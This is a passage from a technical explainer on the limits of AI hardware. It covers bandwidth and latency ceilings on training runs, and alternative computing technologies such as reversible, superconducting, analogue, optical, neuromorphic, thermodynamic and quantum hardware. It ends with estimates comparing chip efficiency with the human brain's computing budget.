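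A forecast of data centre capacity suggests a similar date. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Lee, 2025) projected that a Microsoft site would manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. If training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the site could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months.

Hardware has changed since 2024, mostly in ways that raise the limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that fast links connected H100s in groups of eight and slower links connected the groups. Rubin systems connect 72 GPUs at full speed. In the simulation, connecting every H100 in the cluster with fast links raised the limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so groups of 72 probably provide part of that gain. Rubin's links between groups are also four times as fast as the H100's, which matches the growth in FP16 speed. But FP8 speed has grown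 almost ninefold, so developers who train in FP8 have less bandwidth per operation than before.

The latency limit, about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP for a three-month run, is much farther away. Reaching it would take about 145 million Rubin GPUs running at peak FP8 speed and drawing some 260 gigawatts, more than half of average US electricity use. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that even a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

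### Bringing memory closer

The bandwidth of one stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 128 gigabytes per second in 2013 to 2,048 in 2026, according to Ma and Patterson. The price per unit of bandwidth also rose, by 35 percent between 2023 and 2025. Ma and Patterson expect that moving the processor into the bottom layer of the stack would cut memory power by a factor of two or three without changing the bandwidth. More radical designs would place memory directly above or below the processor and connect the two across their whole surface.

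imec has bonded wafers with connections 400 nanometres apart, which would allow about 6 million per square millimetre. An entire HBM4 stack has 2,048 data pins. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* describes plans to put cache, a small and fast memory, in the layer of silicon beneath the processor. The planned bandwidth rises from 0.01 terabytes per second per square millimetre at A14, in about 2028, to 2 at A2, in about 2041. A cache of 800 square millimetres would then deliver 1,600 terabytes per second, over 70 times as much as Rubin's HBM. The 200-fold increase amounts to 50 percent a year, close to the past growth of arithmetic. If imec's dates slip again, the growth will be slower.

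Another approach is to keep the whole model in SRAM. Cerebras makes a single chip out of an entire wafer, so data can cross it without leaving the silicon. Its 2024 version holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM. Ma and Patterson report that language models outgrew the SRAM on chips from Cerebras and another start-up, Groq, and that both companies had to add external memory. With TSMC's smallest cells, 100 gigabytes of SRAM would cover 168 square centimetres, or about twenty full-sized dies, not counting wiring.

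Companies now combine the two kinds of memory. Nvidia pairs Rubin GPUs, which read the prompt, with a system of Groq 3 chips, which help write the reply. Wu and colleagues report that the Groq system has 128 gigabytes of SRAM and a total bandwidth of 40,000 terabytes per second. It could read the 100-gigabyte model in 2.5 microseconds instead of 4.5 milliseconds, but passing results between the chips would take longer than 2.5 microseconds.

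Manohararajah and Thangarasa go further, proposing a chip that runs only one model design and keeps everything in its own memory. In simulation, it serves twelve users at 0.52 millijoules per token, about 690 times less than a B300 uses to serve the same number with the unmodified model. They haven't built the chip, and it would hold only a small model.

### Better links and better algorithms

Optical links help with longer distances because light loses little energy in a fibre. Most of the energy they use goes into converting signals at the ends. Nvidia says moving the optics from a plug-in module into the switch's package cuts the power from 30 watts to 9, or about 6 picojoules per bit. Hashrate Index lists such optics in Nvidia's Spectrum-6 switch, and imec's roadmap puts them in the same package as the processor at the A10 node, around 2030.

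Faster links help most when delays also fall. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled giving every GPU fast links and cutting all delays to a tenth, the limit for efficient runs rose to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Cutting delays alone raised it only to 10²⁹ FLOP.

Changing the training method could achieve more than either. Each training step adjusts the weights by an average over a batch of tokens, and a larger batch makes that average less noisy. Beyond a certain size, the noise is so low that adding tokens barely helps. Larger models seem to tolerate larger batches, but researchers disagree about how much larger. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports that one 2024 estimate would raise the efficiency limit to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A more generous estimate would raise it to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which the paper calls rather optimistic. Models with fewer, wider layers would also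 help, since they need fewer sequential operations.

Sparse models, which use only some of their experts for each token, raised the simulated limit for H100s to 7 × 10²⁸. They also read fewer weights per token when generating text, but batching works less well because different users' tokens need different experts. A model that uses a twentieth of its weights for each token needs about twenty times as many users as a model that uses all of them for each weight it reads to serve the same number of tokens.

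### Distance, delay and design

The speed of light accounts for only a small part of the 9-microsecond delay. Chips that share a layer can sit within 10 metres of one another, a distance light in a fibre covers in 0.05 microseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured how long an A100 running standard software took to do even a tiny matrix multiplication, and it needed at least 4.5 microseconds. Switches and communication between chips account for most of the rest. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think engineers could cut the total delay to about a tenth without a new kind of technology, which would raise the latency limit a hundredfold.

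The speed of light matters more between distant sites. A signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometres of fibre and back, nearly three times as long as the 3.6-millisecond steps of a run at the latency limit. Such a run would have to stay in one place or exchange results between sites less often than every step.

The energy needed to move data also depends partly on physics, because longer wires take more energy to charge, but designers choose how far the data travel. If a stack moved each bit only 0.05 millimetres, the wire would use 0.01 picojoules per bit at the same energy per millimetre, several hundred times less than reading a bit from HBM4 takes today. Such a stack would be hard to cool, so Ma and Patterson suggest running its processor at a lower speed and voltage. This would slow text generation only a little, because most of the arithmetic circuits are idle during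 it anyway.

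## Can other kinds of hardware get past these limits?

Several kinds of hardware can get past limits that apply to conventional CMOS chips, and engineers have built working examples of each. Most of these examples are tiny, though, and most of those big enough to run an ordinary neural network are no more efficient than the best GPUs. To matter for AI, a new device has to multiply large matrices efficiently, even when memory, cooling and conversion are included.

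A device that speeds up one step of a job leaves the other steps as slow as before. If the step takes up a fraction p of the running time, and the device does it s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, from 1967. For example, if matrix multiplication takes 80 percent of the time and a new chip does it 100 times as fast, the job speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.2 + 0.008), or 4.8. An infinitely fast chip would only bring that to 5. The law applies to energy too. When a GPU writes text for a single user, fetching the weights takes about 200 times as much energy as the arithmetic, so hardware that made only the arithmetic free would save about half a percent.

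### Reversible and adiabatic chips

An ordinary chip wastes energy every time it charges a wire. Because the power supply delivers charge at the full voltage V from the start, half the energy (½CV², where C is the wire's capacitance) turns into heat in the transistor, and the other half is stored on the wire. To return the wire to 0, the chip connects it to ground, which turns the stored half into heat too. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) cites an industry projection that the energy of a typical logic signal will stop falling at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules around 2030. That is 70,000 times the Landauer limit, so engineers could reduce signal energy a great deal before the energy needed to erase bits matters.

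Adiabatic chips raise the supply voltage gradually, which keeps the voltage across each transistor small. If the ramp lasts a time T and the transistor's resistance is R, the current is CV/T and the heat is

(CV/T)² × R × T = (2RC/T) × ½CV²

Charging with a voltage ramp 20 times as long as RC produces a tenth of the usual heat. The supply voltage then ramps down, and the charge flows back into the supply. A coil usually stores the returning energy and releases it in the next cycle.

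To recover the charge without a sudden jump in voltage, the circuit needs a record of which wires hold a 1. Reversible logic provides this record because it keeps enough information to work out the earlier values.

*Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) reports simulations of partly reversible circuits in a TSMC process. At 100 MHz, the simplest gate used up to 5.2 times less energy than its conventional counterpart, and an AND gate used up to 3.7 times less. A companion study, *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026), reports a 5.3-fold saving for an adder from ramping the voltage up and down in a triangular wave.

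Running these circuits more slowly would not reduce the loss to zero. The transistor that returns the charge stops conducting once the supply falls below its threshold voltage, and the energy still on the wire is lost. With a supply of 0.9 volts and a threshold of 0.3 volts, this loss is a ninth of the stored energy, however slow the ramp. A longer cycle also increases the energy lost to leakage, because the transistors leak for longer.

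The savings would probably be smaller in a real processor. Łukowski and colleagues compared their gates with conventional gates that switch in every cycle. An adiabatic gate of this type does charge and discharge one of its two outputs every cycle, but only about a tenth of the transistors in a typical conventional chip switch in any one cycle. At that rate, a fivefold saving would become a twofold loss. (The multipliers in an AI chip are busier than average, so the result for them would be better than this.)

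The supply uses energy too. The oscillator that Łukowski and colleagues designed draws 835 microwatts by itself at 3 GHz. It can drive 1,024 gates without much distortion, which works out to 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per gate in each cycle, more than the roughly 10⁻¹⁶ joules that the simplest gate uses at its best setting.

A few groups have measured real chips. Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, built a 16-neuron network that sorts 8 × 8 pixel images of arrows into four directions. It runs at 1 MHz and classifies more than 95 percent of them correctly. It used 2.1 times less energy than a simulated conventional version of the same circuit, and 6.8 times less after 500 operations without recharging, partly because its voltage had dropped by then. Both figures exclude losses in the external power supply. In simulations that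 report those losses separately, including them cuts the average saving from about 2.7-fold to 1.8-fold.

#### Vaire's test chip

Vaire Computing, a London start-up, is trying to turn reversible logic into a product. Its test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with a power supply on the same chip, and Vaire's Michael Frank told Science News, in *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, that no earlier chip had done this. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines a recovery factor:

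Rf = energy delivered to the logic ÷ energy lost as heat, in each cycle

The chip therefore recycles a share 1 − 1/Rf of its energy, so an ordinary chip, with an Rf of 1, recycles nothing. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, Ice River achieved factors of 1.77 with a plain array of capacitors and 1.41 with an adder at 500 MHz, which means it recycled 44 percent and 29 percent of the energy. The adder's result is the better guide to how a processor would perform, and it fits the saving of about 30 percent that Science News reported from a test in August 2025.

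Vaire had hoped for more. In *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, Clarke reported the figure that simulations had predicted, and in May 2025 Vaire told Kahn (2025) that its technology could halve the electricity used for many computations. Vaire's engineers had worked mostly on the power supply and kept the logic simple, so a second chip may well do better.

Vaire's long-term projections are far higher, with a theoretical improvement of up to 4,000 times, according to FirstPrinciples, which also reports that Vaire plans a competitive chip in 2027 or 2028. A 4,000-fold improvement would require recycling 99.975 percent of the energy. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) models a circuit that recycles 29/30, or about 97 percent.

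#### Slow chips and their price

*RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing adiabatic circuits, warns that an energy figure for such a circuit means little without its speed, since running the circuit more slowly always makes the figure look better. In the ideal case, a chip at half speed uses half as much energy per operation and does half as many operations per second, so it draws a quarter of the power. Two of these chips can therefore do the work of one full-speed chip using half the electricity. Quanta Magazine (2025) presents AI as the most promising application because its work divides easily among many processors, and cooler chips can also sit closer together.

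At present prices, it isn't worth buying extra reversible chips and running them all more slowly to save energy. Five years of electricity for an H100 costs about a tenth of the chip's 2023 price of $30,000. Even if H100s were perfectly adiabatic, buying a second one and running both at half speed would save only $1,500 in electricity. Reversible chips make economic sense only if chips become much cheaper, or if a data centre can't get more power at a reasonable price. In principle, reversible chips can multiply matrices of any size, but so far Vaire has demonstrated them with adders and shift registers.

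### Superconducting logic

Superconducting wires have no resistance to a steady current, so they could avoid most of the energy loss that occurs in the wires of ordinary chips. The switch is a Josephson junction, a thin barrier between two superconductors. In the best-known designs, a bit is a brief voltage pulse. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a survey of unusual hardware for neural networks, gives switching energies in the attojoule (10⁻¹⁸ joule) range and clock rates of tens to hundreds of gigahertz.

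These circuits work at about 4 kelvin, and somebody has to pay for the cooling. By Carnot's rule, a refrigerator that moves heat Q from 4.2 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin needs work of at least

W = Q × (300 − 4.2)/4.2 ≈ 70 Q

Each joule the chip uses requires at least 71 joules of electricity, including the original joule. The large helium plants at particle accelerators need roughly 250, and a small laboratory cooler may need several thousand.

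A slower design, the adiabatic quantum flux parametron, uses less energy than a conventional transistor even when cooling is included. It changes state gradually, like the adiabatic CMOS circuits. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Nobuyuki Yoshikawa's group in Japan, in which an 8-bit adder dissipated 24kT per junction. At 4.2 kelvin this is 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, about half the Landauer limit at room temperature. Including the energy used for cooling raises the figure to 10⁻¹⁹ joules with a perfect refrigerator, which is 24kT at room temperature, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules with a helium plant. If a logic gate needs a dozen junctions, it uses about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules with the helium plant, roughly 25 times less than the 10⁻¹⁶ joules that Reilly and Lloyd estimate for one logical operation in a 5-nanometre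 transistor.

*Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (Herr, 2025) describes how to get closer to the Landauer limit. Each gate copies its inputs so that it can work reversibly, and another circuit then erases the copies, dissipating kT ln 2 per copy. With realistic manufacturing errors, average dissipation would be about seven times the limit. These figures are calculated for a design that nobody has yet built at scale, and Herr doesn't expect it to suit high-performance computers. The circuits are slow and bulky, and would do about a thousand times less computing per unit of chip area than pulse-based circuits.

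Memory is a harder problem than logic. A 100-gigabyte model would need either an enormous cold memory or constant streaming of its weights from ordinary room-temperature memory, which would use as much energy as it does now. Signals leaving the cold circuits also have to be raised from millivolts to about a volt.

A vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconducting film, could serve as a memory cell at low temperatures. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, found vortices in a niobium film that could rest in either of two neighboring spots. They pushed a vortex back and forth with an alternating current and tracked it with a magnetic sensor on the tip of a probe. They calculated the work done in each cycle from the delay between the push and the movement.

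For one pair of spots, the work was as low as 1.6 × 10⁻²² joules, four times the Landauer limit at 4.2 kelvin. It was about ten times higher at 100 kHz than at 300 Hz. The method needs a steady alternating push, so it couldn't be used to erase the bit. Simulations in the same study suggest that erasing it would take less than ten times the limit. A memory would also need wires and sensors for every cell, whereas this experiment used a microscope to read a single vortex.

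Superconducting logic can multiply matrices, but the circuits are still small. MANA, a 4-bit processor from Yoshikawa's group, has about 20,000 junctions, while an AI chip has more than 100 billion transistors.

### Analogue computing inside memory

Reversible and superconducting circuits reduce the energy of each switch. Analogue in-memory computing attacks the cost of moving weights, which matters more for generating text. Each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it. The chip applies each input as a voltage V to a row of cells. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its conductance G times the voltage, and the currents from all the cells in a column add up on a shared wire:

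Iⱼ = G₁ⱼV₁ + G₂ⱼV₂ + … + GₙⱼVₙ

This is the sum of products that a neural network layer computes. An array of 256 × 256 cells does 65,536 multiplications at once without moving the weights.

In 2023 IBM published results from an analogue chip with 35 million cells of phase-change memory, a material whose conductance depends on how much of it has crystallised. The chip sustained up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, slightly more than the 11.8 trillion FP8 operations that AMD's MI455X achieves at its peak. This is impressive for a chip from the 14-nanometre generation, but much less than one might expect from a radical change of design. IBM also ran a speech recognition model with about 45 million weights on five of these chips. At about nine million weights per chip, a model with 100 billion weights would need some 11,000 chips.

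Analogue signals are also imprecise. Each extra bit of precision halves the spacing between the levels a circuit has to distinguish, and keeping them equally distinct from thermal noise takes four times the energy. Going from 4 bits to 8 therefore takes 256 times as much energy where thermal noise sets the limit, whereas a digital multiplier needs only about four times as much. The trend towards FP4, a 4-bit number format, therefore helps analogue hardware. Manufacturing differences add further errors, and the conductance of phase-change cells drifts over time.

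Each column's output must also be converted to a digital number before the next step. If a conversion takes 1 picojoule and a column adds up 256 products, the conversion uses about 4 femtojoules (4 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per product. Larger arrays spread this energy over more products, but voltage drops along their longer wires, which makes the sum inaccurate if the array is too large.

In-memory arrays suit weights that stay the same. A language model also multiplies by the key-value cache, which grows with every token, so cells that wear out or are slow to write are poorly suited to it. Training changes all the weights at every step. Designers can leave these jobs to digital circuits, but Amdahl's law then limits the overall gain.

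### Optical computing

Light can do the same sums. An input sets the brightness of a beam, a component lets through a fraction of the light proportional to a weight, and a detector adds up the light from many beams. Light loses very little energy crossing a chip, so optical computing avoids the energy used to charge wires and, in principle, most of the energy used for multiplication.

The physical minimum energy for multiplying with light is very low. A detector that counts n photons has a random error of about √n, so distinguishing 256 levels takes about 256², or 65,536, photons. At the infrared wavelength that fibre networks use, these photons carry about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. If the detector adds up 128 products, each product needs less than 10⁻¹⁶ joules, a few thousand times less than the 0.25 picojoules needed to multiply two FP8 numbers electronically.

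In practice the electronics around the light use far more. In April 2025 the American company Lightmatter published results in *Nature* from an optical processor that ran several standard neural networks, including an image classifier and a small language model, nearly as accurately as electronic chips do. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion FP16 operations for Nvidia's H100, which came out three years earlier. (The number formats differ somewhat, so the comparison is rough.)

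Optical components are also large. They can't be much smaller than the wavelength of the light, which is over a micrometre, and many are tens of micrometres long. Lightmatter's cores each handle a 128 × 128 matrix. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs would have to be split into more than 6,000 pieces to run on such a core, and the weights for each piece would come from electronic memory. Optical hardware can do matrix multiplication, AI's main operation, but it doesn't remove the memory bottleneck. Light has a clearer advantage in carrying data between chips.

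### Brain-inspired chips

Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips keep memory next to the circuits that use it. Many also have artificial neurons that send brief signals, called spikes, and do almost nothing between them. This saves energy when most neurons are silent, but in most language models nearly every neuron is active at every step, so it saves little.

Raghav and colleagues list a 2024 spiking chip with 1,024 neurons that uses 150 picojoules per spike operation at 80 Hz. An MI455X GPU at its peak needs about 0.17 picojoules to multiply two FP8 numbers and add the result to a total. Each spike operation would have to replace almost 900 of these steps for the spiking chip to match the GPU's energy use, not counting the energy used by the GPU's memory.

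Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic computer from 2024, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and 1.15 billion neurons, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel reported more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule on a conventional network, which would beat today's GPUs. But its engineers had removed nine tenths of the test network's connections, and only about a tenth of the neurons were active at a time, so a dense language model wouldn't run nearly as efficiently.

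The strongest results come from IBM's NorthPole (2023), an ordinary digital chip that doesn't use spikes. It spreads 224 megabytes of memory among its arithmetic circuits and uses no external memory while it runs. In 2024 IBM used sixteen of these chips to run a language model with 3 billion weights, taking less than a millisecond per token. The test performed real matrix multiplication on a useful model, but each chip held only about 190 million weights, so a model with 100 billion would need more than 500 chips. That number won't fall quickly, because the chip's memory is SRAM, which has almost stopped shrinking.

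Spiking networks are also harder to train. The usual method adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the output, but a spiking neuron either fires or doesn't, so a small change often has no effect. Researchers have workarounds, and they usually run the training on GPUs.

### Thermodynamic and probabilistic chips

Ordinary chips use enough energy to drown out thermal noise. Thermodynamic chips let the noise do part of the work, which suits problems whose answer is a random sample. The basic component in one type is a probabilistic bit, which flips between 0 and 1 by itself. Its neighbours push it towards one value or the other, and

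P(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where x is the sum of those pushes, each multiplied by a weight. With x at 0 the bit is 1 half the time, and with x at 3 it is 1 about 95 percent of the time. A network of these bits wanders among its possible states and visits the likely ones most often, so reading it at intervals gives samples. A conventional chip would have to generate random numbers and do the arithmetic for every flip.

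Normal Computing, a New York company, computes with continuously varying voltages. It has built a circuit board with eight coupled circuits and used it to draw samples and invert 8 × 8 matrices. In August 2025 it announced that it had sent the design of its first chip, CN101, for manufacture. Its rival Extropic published a design for probabilistic chips in October 2025 and estimated that they could match a GPU at generating small pictures of clothing using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. That estimate comes from a model of a future system, and generating such pictures is a basic test in machine learning.

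Speed and precision are obstacles even in theory. In the matrix-inverting scheme that Rolandi and colleagues analysed, the random error shrinks with the square root of the measuring time, so each extra decimal digit of precision takes a hundred times as long. They also found that doubling the stiffness of every spring and halving the time wastes no more energy. But the parts then move less, so the sensors have to be more precise, and there is a limit to how stiff real components can be.

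Today's language models do very little sampling, which is the greater obstacle to running them on thermodynamic chips. A model with 100 billion active weights performs about 200 billion operations to calculate the probabilities for the next token, and then makes one random choice. Eliminating the work of making that choice would save almost nothing. Thermodynamic chips would need either a good way to multiply large matrices or a new kind of model, built around sampling, that works as well as a transformer. Extropic is trying to develop such models.

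### Quantum computers

Quantum computers can take fewer steps than classical computers, but only on particular problems, such as factoring and simulating molecules. Nobody has shown a broad speed-up for training or running neural networks. One reason is that these jobs involve huge amounts of classical data. Loading N numbers into a quantum computer generally takes about N steps, which can cancel out the time a faster algorithm saves. Measuring the result also gives only a limited number of bits.

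*Hybrid Quantum Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which networks with a quantum part matched classical ones with far fewer adjustable parameters. It also notes that cooling accounts for most of the energy that superconducting quantum machines use. Better error-corrected machines might offset that energy use on problems where the quantum algorithm is enormously faster, but matrix multiplication isn't known to be one of them.

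### How the alternatives compare

Chips that combine memory and arithmetic are the most likely of these to help AI soon, because they reduce the largest use of energy in generating text and existing factories can make them. The others need either a new supporting technology, such as large cold memories, or a change in what AI models compute.

| Technology | Limit it escapes | Measured result | Main obstacle |
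|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible and adiabatic chips | Energy lost at every switch, and eventually the Landauer limit | 29% of energy recycled in an adder at 500 MHz (Vaire, 2025) | Slow, so the same work needs more chips |
| Superconducting logic | Wire resistance and high switching energy | 24kT per junction at 4.2 kelvin in an 8-bit adder (2019), before cooling | Cooling, bulky circuits and too little cold memory |
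| Analogue in-memory computing | Moving weights from memory | 12.4 trillion operations per joule (IBM, 2023) | Low precision, and poorly suited to data that keep changing |
| Optical computing | Energy to charge wires | 0.8 trillion 16-bit operations per joule (Lightmatter, 2025) | Conversion between light and electronics, and large components |
| Brain-inspired chips | Separate memory, and energy spent on inactive neurons | 3-billion-weight language model on 16 chips (IBM, 2024) | Little memory per chip, and spikes suit few current models |
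| Thermodynamic chips | Energy spent on suppressing noise | 8 × 8 matrices inverted on a circuit board (Normal Computing) | Current AI models do very little sampling |
| Quantum computers | Number of steps, for particular problems | No broad speed-up for neural networks | Errors, cooling and loading data |

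## What does the human brain show about the hardware intelligence needs?

The human brain shows that physics permits human-level intelligence in a volume of about 1.5 litres and on about 20 watts, because the brain is subject to every physical limit on energy, speed and memory that applies to computers. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, found that most estimates of the brain's power consumption lie between 10 and 20 watts, and that at least a quarter of this is used to keep the cells running rather than to send signals.

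The brain also works with slow parts. Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, puts the top firing rate of a brain cell at about 1,000 times per second and the fastest signals at 100 metres per second, both about a million times slower than in a chip. People can still recognise a complicated scene in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps in a row. So some kinds of intelligence need neither a fast clock nor a long chain of steps if enough hardware works in parallel.

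The argument doesn't show that a chip could do the same, because it would hold even if Penrose were right that the brain exploits an uncomputable process, which no digital chip could imitate. It also doesn't show when such hardware could be built, because engineers can know that something is possible without knowing how to build it. AI systems are now more direct evidence of what chips can do than the brain is, since the model that found the new 3SUM algorithm ran on chips.

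AI can be worth running even if it uses far more power than the brain. A machine that did a person's work on 20 kilowatts, about a thousand times the brain's power use, would use $2 of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do. After talking to more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10 percent chance that the tasks would take more than 10²¹.

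These figures estimate how much computing power would be enough, which may be well above the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs by studying an old steel one. The number of bricks that would do the steel's job is enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

He gives most weight to counting signals. The brain's neurons send each other spikes through junctions called synapses. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives the ranges:

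(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

One FLOP is enough to multiply a spike by the strength of its synapse. The allowance of up to 100 FLOPs covers more complicated effects, including the changes in synapses that make up learning, which Carlsmith considers one of the largest uncertainties.

He also looked for parts of the brain's work that computers could already do, and scaled up. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures per second, so keeping pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. Suppose that truly human-level recognition needs 100 times as much, and that it occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex, which has 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. The whole brain would then need

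10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

This fits the first estimate, but Carlsmith calls the two assumptions "very made-up". The same approach applied to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, gives estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁰, depending on how much computing one thinks a retina does and how one scales it up. Another method compares signal flow in the brain with that in supercomputers. Carlsmith cites one such estimate, of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷, without vouching for it.

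His upper bound comes from the Landauer limit. At body temperature, erasing a bit releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain on 20 watts can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

If the brain erased bits the way an ordinary chip does, it could do at most about 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, or 10¹⁹ with current multiplier designs.

But a brain could, in principle, do a lot of useful computing for each bit it erased. For example, finding the prime factors of a number can take an enormous number of FLOPs, yet it needn't erase anything, because the number and its factors determine each other. Carlsmith therefore relies more on what biologists know about the brain's machinery. Cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP, which releases about 25kT when it breaks down, and the brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ of these molecules per second. The computer scientist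 Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do as much as one FLOP, which would put the maximum at about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs per second.

Even this bound is probably far too high. In notes published by Open Philanthropy, the physicist Jared Kaplan likened a Landauer bound on the brain to using the world's population as an upper bound on fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. He still found the bound a useful answer to people who say that nobody has any idea how much computing the brain does.

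### One chip and one brain

Nvidia's Rubin GPU performs up to 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FP8 operations per second on 1,800 watts. That is 17.5 times Carlsmith's central figure, using 90 times the brain's power. The table compares the efficiency a chip would need to meet each of his budgets on 20 watts with Rubin's peak efficiency and the ceiling Ho and colleagues estimated for CMOS, both in FP8.

| FLOP per second needed | FLOP/J needed at 20 watts | Compared with Rubin | Compared with the CMOS ceiling |
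|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | Rubin is 19 times better than needed | 2,400 times below |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | Rubin falls short by a factor of 5 | 24 times below |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | Rubin falls short by a factor of 500 | 4 times above |

Within the range Carlsmith finds plausible, today's chips may already be more efficient than they need to be to match the brain on 20 watts, or conventional chips may never be efficient enough.

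At one byte per synapse, a copy of the brain's connections would fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes, the memory of about 350 to 3,500 Rubin GPUs. Those GPUs would draw 0.6 to 6 megawatts. They could also do far more arithmetic than one brain needs, and Cannell points out that such a cluster could run many copies of the same network at once. He estimated that about 1,000 GPUs from 2021 could hold one brain-sized network and run 1,000 copies of it. However, nobody has shown that an AI needs as many weights as a brain has synapses.

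### Why the comparison is unsafe

Nobody knows how much of what happens in a synapse or a neuron counts as computing. Chemicals drift between cells, neighbouring neurons affect each other through electric fields, and the branches of a single neuron may process signals on their own. Carlsmith guesses that most of this adds little to the total computation required. But one group trained a neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron in detail, and running such a network for every neuron in the brain could take about 10²¹ FLOP per second. Much of that detail might be irrelevant to thinking, just as simulating every electron in a pocket calculator would take far more computing than the sums it does.

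Better measurements might not settle this. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. Although they could observe and alter any part of it, the methods failed to give a meaningful account of how it processed information. Biologists have had a map of the worm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

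A computer that matches the brain's operations per second also won't necessarily match its abilities. Nvidia's H100 reached about 10¹⁵ FP16 operations per second in 2022, but having one wasn't enough to build a machine that could do everything a person can. A GPU does just as many operations per second with random weights as with good ones. Conversely, a person who multiplies two long numbers mentally uses a huge number of spikes to do what a chip does in one FLOP. How much hardware a task needs depends on the method, and nobody knows the best method for most of what people do.

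### Is the brain already near the limit?

Cannell thinks the brain is so efficient that conventional chips can never do the same work for much less energy. He puts the brain within about a factor of ten of the limit for a device of its size. He starts from the claim that a reliable switch needs about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 39kT at room temperature).

He then estimates two minimum costs. He treats a wire as a chain of segments a nanometre long, each of which spends roughly that much energy to pass on one bit. The brain has about 10¹⁸ nanometres of wiring, and on average each wire carries 10 bits per second, so the wiring needs at least

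10¹⁸ × 10 × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt

Cannell assumes that each spike triggers a multiplication at a synapse with about 8 bits of precision, which the synapse does by letting charged particles through. Random variation in their number limits the precision, so 8 bits take about 100,000 particles. Over the whole brain, this takes between 0.1 and 1 watt. He takes the brain's actual power to be 10 watts, so there is not much energy left to save.

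His conclusion matters most for how fast AI could improve once it matched people. If the brain were a million times less efficient than the physical limit, engineers who had matched its efficiency could still improve their hardware a millionfold, and AI might help them do it quickly. If the brain is near the limit, hardware that matched its efficiency would have little room left to improve.

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the pseudonymous critic DaemonicSigil rejects each step of Cannell's argument. A device can in principle recover most of the energy that keeps a bit reliable, and lose only kT ln 2. A computer also need not multiply by counting particles. DaemonicSigil calculates that a digital 8-bit multiplication needs less than 0.32 electronvolts, whereas Cannell's method takes about 6,000. The lower figure assumes that the multiplier handles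 its intermediate results reversibly, but even an ordinary multiplier with 320 gates would need only about 6 electronvolts at the Landauer limit.

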